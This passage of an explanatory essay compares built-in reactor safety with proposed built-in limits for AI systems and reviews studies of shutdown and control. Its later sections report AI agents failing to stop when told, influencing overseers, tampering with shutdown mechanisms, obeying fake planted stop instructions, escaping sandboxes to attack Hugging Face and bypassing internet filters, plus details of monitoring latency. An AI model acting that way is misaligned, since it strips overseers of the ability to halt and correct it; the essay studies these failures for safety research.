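Lyman's argument about the timing is stronger. NRC staff had not finally decided whether the functional containment was adequate, and he argues that adding a conventional containment after construction begins would be impractical. The staff credited their speed to a dedicated team, extensive audits and shorter documents, and denied cutting corners on safety. The advisory committee supported the permit but left many questions for the operating license, including the response to reactivity accidents, the passive cooling, sodium fires and the containment.

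According to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026), the permit doesn't approve the design, and the plant cannot operate until the commissioners find the final version safe. TerraPower expects to finish construction by the end of February 2031. This arrangement protects the public as long as the NRC is willing to reject an almost complete plant or demand expensive changes to it.

### What built-in safety costs

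The clearest published figures on the drawbacks of built-in safety come from HTR-PM, the Chinese helium-cooled plant that lost its cooling in the 2023 tests. Its builders kept the core large and the power low so that decay heat could escape without pumps. Power Magazine reports that each cubic meter of the core produces about 3.2 megawatts, roughly one-thirtieth as much as in a commercial pressurized water reactor. At that density, a 200-megawatt core takes up about 63 cubic meters, compared with about 2 in a pressurized water reactor. Matching a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would take 15 such reactors, each with its own vessel.

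In return, HTR-PM doesn't need the emergency core cooling system that forces water into a pressurized water reactor's core after an accident. Its builders still put the cost of its electricity at about 20 percent more than that of commercial pressurized water plants. That figure is for the plant as built, so it should already include the savings from the missing equipment. In this first plant, those savings didn't cover the added cost of the larger reactors and everything else that made it expensive.

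The 20 percent extra cost reflects both safety features and HTR-PM's position as a demonstration plant competing with a mature industry. Its builders expect mass production to close the gap, though they have an interest in presenting the plant favorably. The extra cost pays mainly for removing decay heat passively. It doesn't eliminate the trip system, since HTR-PM's control rods went in during its tests.

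Built-in protection has different drawbacks in sodium-cooled reactors. Their cores are compact, but stronger protection may require pumps that take longer to stop, more control rods or less power from the same core. Mueller and Wade thought such choices could make the risk almost as low as a designer wanted, with some loss of performance. Natrium's designers hope to recover part of the cost by putting the steam generators and turbine in a separate part of the plant, where no equipment has to meet nuclear safety standards, and by using thinner walls around the coolant, which its low pressure allows.

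The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the cost of the Kemmerer plant at $10 billion for 345 megawatts of electricity, or about $29,000 per kilowatt. That figure is for a first-of-a-kind project and doesn't separate out the cost of built-in safety.

### First protection or last reserve?

The numbers from Argonne make a respectable case for relying on feedback first. Mueller and Wade estimated that the pumps or heat sink would fail about once in five years, and that a single scram system in the new designs would fail about once in a million demands. Suppose that feedback fails once in 1,000 demands, the upper end of their estimate, and compare it with a simpler scram that is no more reliable:

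| Protection | Chance of failure per demand | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 years |
| Full trip system alone | 1 in a million | 5 million years |
| Feedback and a simpler scram | 1 in a million | 5 million years |
| Feedback and a full trip system | 1 in a billion | 5 billion years |

A scram backed by feedback can fail 1,000 times as often as a full trip system and still give the same result as that system alone. Supporters of this approach can reasonably ask why a plant should pay for both feedback and a full trip system. Mueller and Wade also expected sodium pools to allow "fewer and less stringent trip settings", which would mean fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

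However, the table assumes that feedback and the scram fail independently, and it covers only accidents that feedback can normally handle. An earthquake that distorts the core could affect both, as could a fault that withdraws several rods and keeps them from going back in. The billion-to-one figure in particular is more precise than current knowledge of such events can justify.

Fuel damage is another reason to keep the scram as the first response. If Natrium lost its pumps once every five years and relied on feedback instead of a scram, its owner might have to replace damaged pins each time. With a scram, that damage would occur only when the trip system failed.

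The licensing rules also favor a full trip system. The method TerraPower uses generally leaves out accidents that happen fewer than five times in 10 million years, although analysts must still check that slightly rarer ones would not have drastic consequences. At Argonne's rate of one event in five years, the scram must fail fewer than 2.5 times in a million demands for unprotected accidents to fall below that cutoff. A simpler scram that failed once in 1,000 demands would put them at 400 times the cutoff. TerraPower would then have to include them in its licensing basis and show that the plant could withstand them, including the broken pins.

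NRC staff acknowledge that risk analysts have less experience with the reliability of passive components than with that of pumps and valves. Natrium will be the first plant to use a new inspection program meant to keep passive components as reliable as analysts assume.

For now, the case for using feedback as a reserve behind a full trip system is stronger than the case for putting feedback first. Putting feedback first is easiest to justify when the heat sink fails but the pumps keep running, because that accident unfolds slowly. A plant with good measurements of its own feedbacks could safely use less sensitive trips for such events, while a loss of the pumps would still drop the rods at once. Whether feedback comes first or serves as a reserve, someone may still have to step in to end fission permanently, as Mueller and Kramer point out in *Cladding failure probability modeling for risk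 evaluations of fast reactors*.

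## What would a built-in limit be in an AI system?

Machine-learning software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) took four safety strategies from older branches of engineering and looked for their equivalents in this kind of software. Two of them roughly correspond to the choice between built-in and added protection in reactors.

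Inherently safe design, the first of four strategies, removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, a designer can leave hydrogen out of an airship instead of adding equipment to keep the hydrogen from igniting. The IAEA defined "inherent" the same way in 1991. The second strategy, safe fail, makes sure that a system causes no harm when it fails. Varshney's examples include electrical fuses, safety valves on boilers and the dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go. The other two strategies are safety margins and procedures such as audits and training.

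Under this scheme, EBR-II's core was closer to a fuse than to an airship without hydrogen. The hazard remained, but excess heat stopped fission, much as excess current melts a fuse and breaks the circuit.

Varshney's examples of inherently safe design in software are models simple enough for people to read and models that ignore information with no causal link to the outcome. Otherwise, a program that reads X-rays might learn to rely on a mark left by one hospital's machine and then fail at other hospitals. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that explaining a complex model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model follows.

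For safe fail, Varshney suggests a "reject option", in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low and a person takes over. But a model's stated confidence is unreliable in cases unlike its training data, so the option may not trigger when people need it most. Browns Ferry's float switches had a similar weakness, because they stayed dry while water collected elsewhere. Varshney and Alemzadeh also note that a person can't take over a decision that lasts milliseconds, which leaves only automatic stops like the dead man's switch.

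### Who has to be careful?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses a hypothetical mistake to argue for building safety into AI systems. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a user asks a future language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text) to design a fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, and he shares it online without asking whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If he had asked, the model would have told him that someone could, but now nobody can take the plans back.

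Wentworth concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. Powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people to understand fully, where users are also least likely to notice a danger. He compares each chance of a mistake to a roll of the dice, which a designer makes once and users make every time they use the system.

Suppose each use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that the user overlooks something disastrous. Over 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent, and over 100,000 uses a disaster is almost certain. Relying on a designer with a 1 in 100 chance of getting the same problem wrong would be much safer. However, the designer's mistake would be present in every copy of the system, just as a reactor core whose feedback was misjudged could overheat every time the same accident happened.

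One reader replied that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, so the risk from users could also fall over time. This is a fair point about accidents people can learn from, but it is less reassuring about a first mistake that nobody can undo.

Wentworth's example of good design is a table saw that stops when skin touches the blade. The saw protects careless users with a sensor and a brake, which in reactor terms are a trip system. A designer can therefore take full responsibility for safety and still choose an added stop mechanism instead of a built-in limit.

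### Ceilings and feedbacks

Reactors have two kinds of built-in limit, and the difference matters for AI. One kind is a fixed ceiling, which is set by the design and does not respond to events. For example, the low power density of HTR-PM, the Chinese helium-cooled plant, caps the decay heat in the core whether the plant is running normally or has just lost its cooling.

Temperature feedback does respond, as when EBR-II's power fell because its sodium got hotter. If x measures the danger and y measures how strongly the system can keep going, then

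ceiling: y ≤ y_max, whatever x is

feedback: y falls as x rises, and reaches zero before x does harm

A ceiling has to be low enough for the worst case, so it reduces performance all the time. Wentworth makes the same point about AI, observing that it is easy to design a system that is probably safe because it can't do anything impressive. A feedback can leave performance unrestricted until trouble starts, but it can also make the trouble worse, as it did at Chernobyl.

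Researchers have proposed at least four kinds of built-in limits for AI. They apply to what a system knows, whether it has goals, how those goals account for shutdown, and how hard the system pursues them.

### Knowledge the system never learned

A language model that has never read about a subject should be poor at helping with it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data. For safety, they worked with proxy knowledge, meaning relatively harmless biology that overlaps with what a weapon maker would need.

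The filter has two stages. First, a computer checks every document against a list of key terms, which a separate language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data, and more than 90 percent pass this way. In the second stage, a small program trained on about 198,000 labeled documents checks each flagged document and estimates whether it contains the unwanted material. A virology paper that a biologist would consider harmless can therefore stay in the training data. The second stage used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

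O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. For the main phase of training, they skipped the second filtering stage and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the total. For the shorter final phase, which concentrates on specialized and instructive text, they compared two versions. The strict version again deleted every flagged document, or 9.36 percent, while the other used both filtering stages and deleted 4.96 percent.

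This limit holds without anything monitoring the finished model, because it consists of what is missing from the parameters. That makes it the closest of the four families to Varshney's airship without hydrogen. It is a ceiling because the missing information is equally unavailable to a student and a terrorist.

Filtering limits only what the model has stored. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the question or through a search tool. Similarly, a plant with nothing combustible in it is no longer inherently safe from fire once someone brings in gasoline. This gap could be useful for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers only.

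Filtering also seems to do little to reduce tendencies such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise facts to be rude or go along with a harmful request.

### A predictor without goals

A second family of limits leaves the system's knowledge in place and tries to remove the motive for misusing it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but does not pursue goals. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a capable agent with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal.

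The Scientist AI would instead consider many theories that could explain its data, weigh each by how probable it is, and average their predictions:

P(answer) = Σ P(theory) × P(answer if the theory is true)

Suppose an AI system assigns a 90 percent probability to a theory that puts the risk of an experiment going badly at 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent probability to a rival theory that puts it at 20 percent. If the system used only the more likely theory, it would report a risk of 0.1 percent. Weighting each theory's estimate by its probability gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2 percent, so accounting for uncertainty makes the system's answer more cautious.

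Two further measures are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. Training would reward it only for how accurately it explains a fixed set of data, regardless of what its answers cause in the world. The system could also answer as if it did not exist, so that it could not make a prediction come true by announcing it. Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because more computing brings it closer to the single best solution to its training problem.

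*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a more formal design. Before training, software would rewrite most sources as records of who claimed what. If someone had written "I must not be switched off", the system would learn to explain why that person wrote it, and would be less likely to copy the sentiment. The paper gives requirements for this software but not a finished program.

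Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nobody may adjust the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after it gave its answers. This rules out the common practice of rewarding a model when people like its responses.

According to the paper's central theorem, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor under certain assumptions. The reasoning resembles the case for redundant trip channels. To cause the kind of harm the theorem covers, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 20 errors, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 occurring together would be 1 in 10²⁰. As with trip channels, a shared cause would invalidate this calculation. If something in training had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing all 20 errors at once,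 the overall risk would be about 1 in 1,000. Consequence-invariance is an attempt to exclude the most worrying shared cause, which is a reward for steering events.

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the misuse of accurate predictions. It also measures danger by what someone could reasonably expect from the available data, so its guarantee excludes hazards that the data do not reveal.

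The predictor's lack of goals is a ceiling, with its ambition set as near to zero as training can bring it. The design adds a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate whether giving an answer would cause harm. It compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the answer when the difference in their logarithms exceeds a threshold, α. If silence carries a 0.1 percent chance of harm and answering carries 1 percent, the difference is

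ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.3

With α set at 1, the guardrail would withhold the answer. This part of the design has a sensor, a setpoint and an automatic response, so it is a trip system, even though the sensor is an AI model. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build the predictor into an agent. They place any agency the system needs in separate code that the guardrail can block.

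### Goals that do not oppose shutdown

In two proposals, philosophers accept that AI systems will have goals and try to choose goals that make shutdown easy. Elliott Thornley proposes training a system to have no preference about when people shut it down. For example, an operator might be able to switch off a coin-collecting system at noon or at midnight. Among plans that end at noon, the system should prefer the one that collects the most coins, and the same goes for plans that end at midnight. It should have no preference between a noon plan and a midnight plan.

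Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. A system that is indifferent between three coins by noon and five by midnight would prefer midnight if it could get six coins by then, and would then have a reason to avoid the noon shutdown. A small improvement to one option is less likely to settle the choice for a system that lacks a preference. Someone who can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician usually still can't choose if one of the jobs pays $100 more.

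To train this into a system, Thornley and his collaborators give it the same task repeatedly and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length of run. If each repeat cuts the remaining reward by a tenth, a third noon plan in a row earns 81 percent of what the first did. The system gets the most reward by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can within each one.

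A system like this should make no effort to prevent or cause its own shutdown, so someone else still has to shut it down. Its limit is on how much it resists shutdown, and the closest equivalent in a reactor is a straight, clear channel for the control rod.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the system's only final goal. The designers would put the off switch beyond the system's reach, and people would switch it off in return for useful work. If the system became able to break through its restrictions, it would use that ability to shut itself down, so a system more capable of escaping would stop sooner. One worry is that the system might find it easier to frighten people into switching it off than to do the work.

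### Choosing from the best tenth

The last family of limits restricts how hard a system pursues its goal. Designers usually can't write down everything they care about, so the action that scores highest on a stated goal may be one they would hate. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI system that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed an alternative she called a quantilizer. It starts with an ordinary distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction, q, instead of looking for the best possible action.

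The limit follows from simple arithmetic. Picking from the top tenth discards nine-tenths of the distribution and makes everything that remains ten times as likely. No action can gain more than that, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. If D(a) is the chance of action a in the ordinary distribution and Q(a) is its chance under the quantilizer, then

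Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying each side by the harm that the action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the ordinary distribution / q

Suppose a person acting normally is equally likely to take any of 10,000 actions, ten of which would cause a disaster. The probability of disaster is then 0.001. A system that instead picks at random from the tenth of actions that score best on its stated goal has 1,000 to choose from. In the worst case, these include all ten disastrous actions, so the probability rises to 10 in 1,000, or 0.01. A system that always took the top-scoring action would cause a disaster every time if that action were one of the ten.

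| Fraction sampled, q | Most that harm can multiply | Largest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behavior) | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 (no protection) |

In the table, a smaller q gives better results on the stated goal but a weaker guarantee. When q is below 0.001, the guarantee in this example is worthless.

The bound holds without anyone knowing which actions are disasters. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. The bound also limits a familiar loophole, in which a restrained system builds an unrestrained one to do its work. If a person would do that once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would do it at most once in 100,000.

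This depends on the ordinary distribution being safe. If its real chance of disaster is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the limit for the top tenth rises to 0.1. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate this figure or decide how much risk is acceptable. In practice, a system learns the distribution from examples, and Carey notes that this adds errors that the proof ignores.

The bound also counts harm separately from any good that the stated goal leaves out. Suppose that designers know only that the two roughly cancel in ordinary behavior, leaving an average loss of 0.001. Nine-tenths of actions might each do 1 unit of unmeasured good while the other tenth do an average of 9.01 units of harm:

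0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9.01 = −0.001

If that harmful tenth is also the top-scoring tenth, the quantilizer's expected loss is 9.01 rather than 0.01. Carey therefore finds that the guarantee holds only if the unmeasured good has a known upper limit, and that the protection weakens as this limit rises.

A further assumption is that the system makes only one choice. If a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a person would take each with a probability of 0.1, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.001. A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth of complete plans raises that to at most 0.01. But one that picks from the best tenth separately at each step could make every step certain, and so make the disaster certain. Taylor recognized that ordinary quantilizers do badly when choices repeat. Picking among whole plans avoids the problem, but the system then needs a realistic starting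 distribution of whole plans.

A quantilizer is a ceiling because the factor of ten applies equally to harmless and disastrous actions. It limits how far a system can depart from ordinary behavior, and the program that selects the system's actions enforces the limit.

### Limits on time and computing

Hardware can also limit how much computing an AI system does. A chip could contain a counter that stops the chip after a fixed amount of computing until it receives a new authorization. The counter would do this regardless of the software's goal and without having to detect a fault. Because someone would have to keep renewing the authorization, the counter would also work like a dead man's switch. A system could escape the limit if it could copy itself to machines whose chips lack the counter.

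Bengio and colleagues (2025) mention related restrictions, such as limiting an AI system's knowledge to one field, reducing the range of actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Each reduces what the system can do even when nothing is going wrong.

### What would play the part of heat?

A quantilizer could become a feedback if q changed with the danger. Let h be the expected harm of ordinary behavior in the current situation and r the most harm that the designers will accept. Since the quantilizer's harm is at most h/q, setting

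q = h / r

keeps it within r. With r at 0.01, the system would behave as follows:

| Expected harm of ordinary behavior, h | Fraction sampled, q | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | Pursues its goal hard |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Picks from the best tenth |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | Picks from the better half |
| 0.01 | 1 | Only copies ordinary behavior |
| Above 0.01 | None is low-risk enough | Has to stop |

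This design resembles EBR-II's reactivity balance in that effort falls as danger rises and reaches zero at a set point, but it depends on an estimate of h. If the estimate stays at 0.0001 while the true figure climbs to 0.01, the system keeps choosing from the best hundredth of actions, and the bound on its chance of disaster rises to 1. The Scientist AI's guardrail also depends on an estimate. In the reactor, the heat that threatens the fuel also removes the reactivity, so the response doesn't rely on a reading that could be wrong. The AI designs respond to danger only through a measurement, which makes them closer to trip systems.

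Giving an AI system shutdown as its final goal is the closest match to temperature feedback, because the ability that makes the system dangerous also lets it reach its off switch. But this limit works more like the magnetic latch tested at Joyo, which holds its rod until the sodium is hot enough and then releases it, than like an expanding core. It can also miss some dangers, as the latch can. A system that is dangerous in another way, such as by giving expert advice to a poisoner, may never become able to reach its switch and would keep running. Unlike the latch, the limit also depends on training having produced the intended goal.

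| Proposal | What it limits | What enforces it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Stored knowledge | Gaps in what the model learned | Ceiling |
| Predictor without goals | Pursuit of outcomes | The training method | Ceiling |
| Guardrail on that predictor | Harmful answers | An estimate and a threshold | Added stop mechanism |
| No preference about shutdown | Resistance to shutdown | Trained preferences | Ceiling |
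| Shutdown as the only goal | Running on after gaining the power to escape | A trained goal | Closest to a feedback |
| Quantilizer with fixed q | Departure from ordinary behavior | The program that selects actions | Ceiling |
| Computing quota | Total effort | Circuits in the chip | Ceiling |

Someone would have to measure even a true feedback, as EBR-II's engineers did before their full-power tests. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who moved into AI safety, describes this as normal practice for equipment that has to work the first time. Engineers model how the parts produce the overall performance, then run tests that yield enough data to show what the model left out. The physicist thinks that AI systems able to run a company on their own will need the same treatment, probably applied to their motives instead of to particular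 actions, and that nobody yet knows how to do it. For a system whose goal is its own shutdown, that would mean measuring how strong the goal is and whether it lasts as the system becomes more capable.

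## Could built-in limits in AI replace a separate way to stop it?

Before a built-in limit could replace a separate stop mechanism, its designers would have to show that the limit holds when people attack it and when the system meets situations unlike its training. Researchers have measured this for two proposed limits, filtering a model's training data and training agents to be neutral about when they shut down. The evidence on separate stop mechanisms comes from tests of whether models obey an instruction to halt, and from OpenAI's halts of its own training in August and September 2026.

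### Retraining a filtered model

A company that publishes a model's parameters can no longer monitor the model or take it back. Anyone who downloads it can continue its training on other text, which often removes protections added late in training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of retraining, each of which adjusts the parameters slightly to fit a small batch of text.

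O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the kind of biology the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning it, and filtering outperformed the best protections added after training by more than a factor of ten.

One of those rival methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It soon stopped working when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company could accidentally remove this protection while adapting a model to its own documents. The same retraining left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

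These attacks took fairly little computing. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2,900 chip-hours for filtering the data. A determined group could keep going for much longer, and the experiments don't show how long the limit would last.

An attacker can supply the missing facts more easily than retrain the model. To measure how much supplying them helps, O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the summary alongside the question. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even with the summary, which contained the answer, so the two methods complement each other. But no defense stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the summary.

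O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a dangerous paper through a search tool could also read it without the model. Their point is reassuring if the model only repeats the paper, but less so if it can explain a difficult method or combine it with other methods.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the limit by training models on deliberately false biology texts, but this often improved the models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the texts made the models more familiar with the subject.

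### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the proposal that an agent should have no preference about how long it runs. Their simplest agents collected coins on grids of up to five by five squares before a fixed shutdown time. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. The agents trained on 976 grids and were then tested on 200 new ones.

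The researchers measured neutrality from the probability, p, that the agent chose each possible length of run:

neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p

With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always picks the same one scores 0. Conventionally trained agents scored 0. On the new grids, agents trained for neutrality scored about 0.75 with one learning method and 0.77 with the other. A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 percent of the time, which is still far from an even split.

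The training did not make the agents worse at collecting coins. On the new grids, they collected about 74 percent of what was available in the time they had chosen, compared with 67 and 64 percent for the conventional agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting their behavior too closely to the training grids.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the same choice. On 1,000 new questions, the model chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never chose a worse one. However, the new questions differed from the training questions mainly in the value of the coins. A later write-up, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the training to two models with about 8 billion parameters each.

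In a harder test, the language model could choose whether to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer gave a higher expected reward but reduced human oversight. The other option kept the oversight and gave a higher reward for any given length of run. The conventional model chose to influence the overseer in 91 percent of 100 questions, and the model trained for neutrality did so in 47 percent.

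This is a large improvement, but a fully neutral agent should have kept the oversight every time. Because the 47 percent rate is close to half, the model may have learned to choose randomly between options instead of leaving its shutdown alone. If an agent faced ten such choices, each with an independent 47 percent risk, it would have about a 1 in 570 chance of leaving the overseer alone every time.

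The measure of usefulness also hides a drawback. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that Cullen and colleagues judge performance relative to the length of the run. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4, an agent that splits its choices evenly earns 3 on average. That is a quarter less than an agent that always takes the long run, yet both get the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues chose this measure because counting total coins would reward a preference for running longer. They plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense later.

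### Do models stop when someone tells them to?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models respond to shutdown instructions inserted into records of AI agents doing programming work. The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models from American and Chinese companies. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the instruction came from an authorized operator.

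Models failed to comply with instructions in 0.8 percent of tests based on software repairs, 3.6 percent based on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent based on recorded sessions with real developers. The average is about 1.9 percent, or 19,000 failures per million instructions. Analysts estimate that automatic trip systems in American reactors fail at most about 22 times per million demands.

A trip breaker works without any action by the core, whereas these instructions work only if the model obeys them. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of a well-designed AI stop, which would cut off the model's computing whether or not the model complied. It does show the weakness of relying on a request, because every request to an AI agent depends on the agent to carry it out, much as every automatic signal at Salem depended on two identical breakers.

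In smaller sets of tests, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, and also hid fake shutdown instructions in files that the agents read while working. The results for command-line tasks show two opposite kinds of failure:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Stopped for a fake instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
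| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The models that obeyed real stop instructions most readily also tended to obey fake ones when they had no way to check where an instruction came from. Reactor engineers make a similar tradeoff between missed trips and false trips when they decide how many channels must agree. The signature check made missed stops much rarer for most of the models.

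In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the instruction was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Others treated a warning that their budget was almost used up as a reason to hurry. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to stop simply issued their next command, so a monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

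Biyani and colleagues tested only what happens after an instruction arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as perfectly obedient. They cite an earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The final cutoff is therefore best placed where the agent cannot reach it.

### OpenAI's halts

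OpenAI halted its models without needing their consent, but people first had to learn that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an early example. Staff using a long-running model internally saw failures that tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

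A more serious incident had happened the week before, when a security evaluation of OpenAI's models turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes the attack to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

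OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first paused its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI then checked each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions, on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

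OpenAI had monitored its models before the attack, but not in every training run or other task that involved tools. Its new system has detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

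A dangerous process could therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection, whereas a reactor scram takes two or three seconds. OpenAI has automated the detection, but people still decide whether to stop an agent, and they may need time to understand what it is doing. An automatic cutoff would be faster, but it would also stop more harmless work.

In September, OpenAI again halted work on its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the halt to September 20, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for these models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over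 the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These episodes show that a company can stop its own training, even at considerable cost. But the August halt came after an attack on an outside company, and the new controls did not prevent another escape a month later. Added stops have worked too poorly in AI to count as a finished alternative to built-in limits.

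### Danger does not make an AI system weaker

In EBR-II, the heat that threatened the fuel also reduced fission. No known law makes an AI system less capable as it becomes more dangerous. A model that gets better at breaking into computers usually also becomes more useful to programmers, and nothing about the improvement slows the model down.

Physics alone does not guarantee that a reactor will limit itself. Heat always changes a core's reactivity, but at Chernobyl and EBR-I it raised reactivity instead of lowering it. Designers had to choose materials and shapes that made heat lower reactivity. AI designers could in principle do something similar, for example by giving a system the goal of shutting itself down, but they would have to create that response through training.

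A better reply is that ceilings don't need such a link. A filtered model lacks certain facts whether or not it cooperates, and a computing quota in a chip applies to every program. O'Brien and colleagues' results support filtering for dangers that require specialized knowledge. Filtering is much harder to apply to hacking, because removing a model's knowledge of software would also remove much of its value.

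Unlike neutrons in a reactor, an AI system can also look for ways around a built-in limit, such as searching for the missing facts or moving to another computer. Designers can block these known routes with isolated networks and restricted tools, but the limit then depends on that added equipment working, much as Natrium's feedback depends on an interlock to keep several control rods from coming out together.

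### Fermi's pile and the problem of measurement

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a companion essay to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the first nuclear reactor to argue that AI is harder to make safe than a reactor. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium, with no containment building, under the stands of a university sports ground in Chicago. On December 2, Fermi ordered a control rod withdrawn another 12 inches and predicted that the radioactivity would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down.

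Fermi raised the multiplication factor to only 1.0006, or about 9 cents of reactivity, because he knew that delayed neutrons kept the chain reaction's growth slow as long as reactivity stayed below one dollar. According to the essay, this understanding prevented a disaster, and inspectors and rulebooks would have been little help without it. Nobody understands AI systems nearly as well as Fermi understood his reactor.

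The essay concedes that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced three times the expected yield because its designers thought one form of lithium was inert. Fermi also had control rods and emergency cadmium to absorb neutrons, so he did not rely on theory alone. Designing a reliable feedback requires knowing what causes it, but an operator can trip a reactor before anyone understands what went wrong. Fermi's example therefore supports keeping a separate stop when understanding is incomplete.

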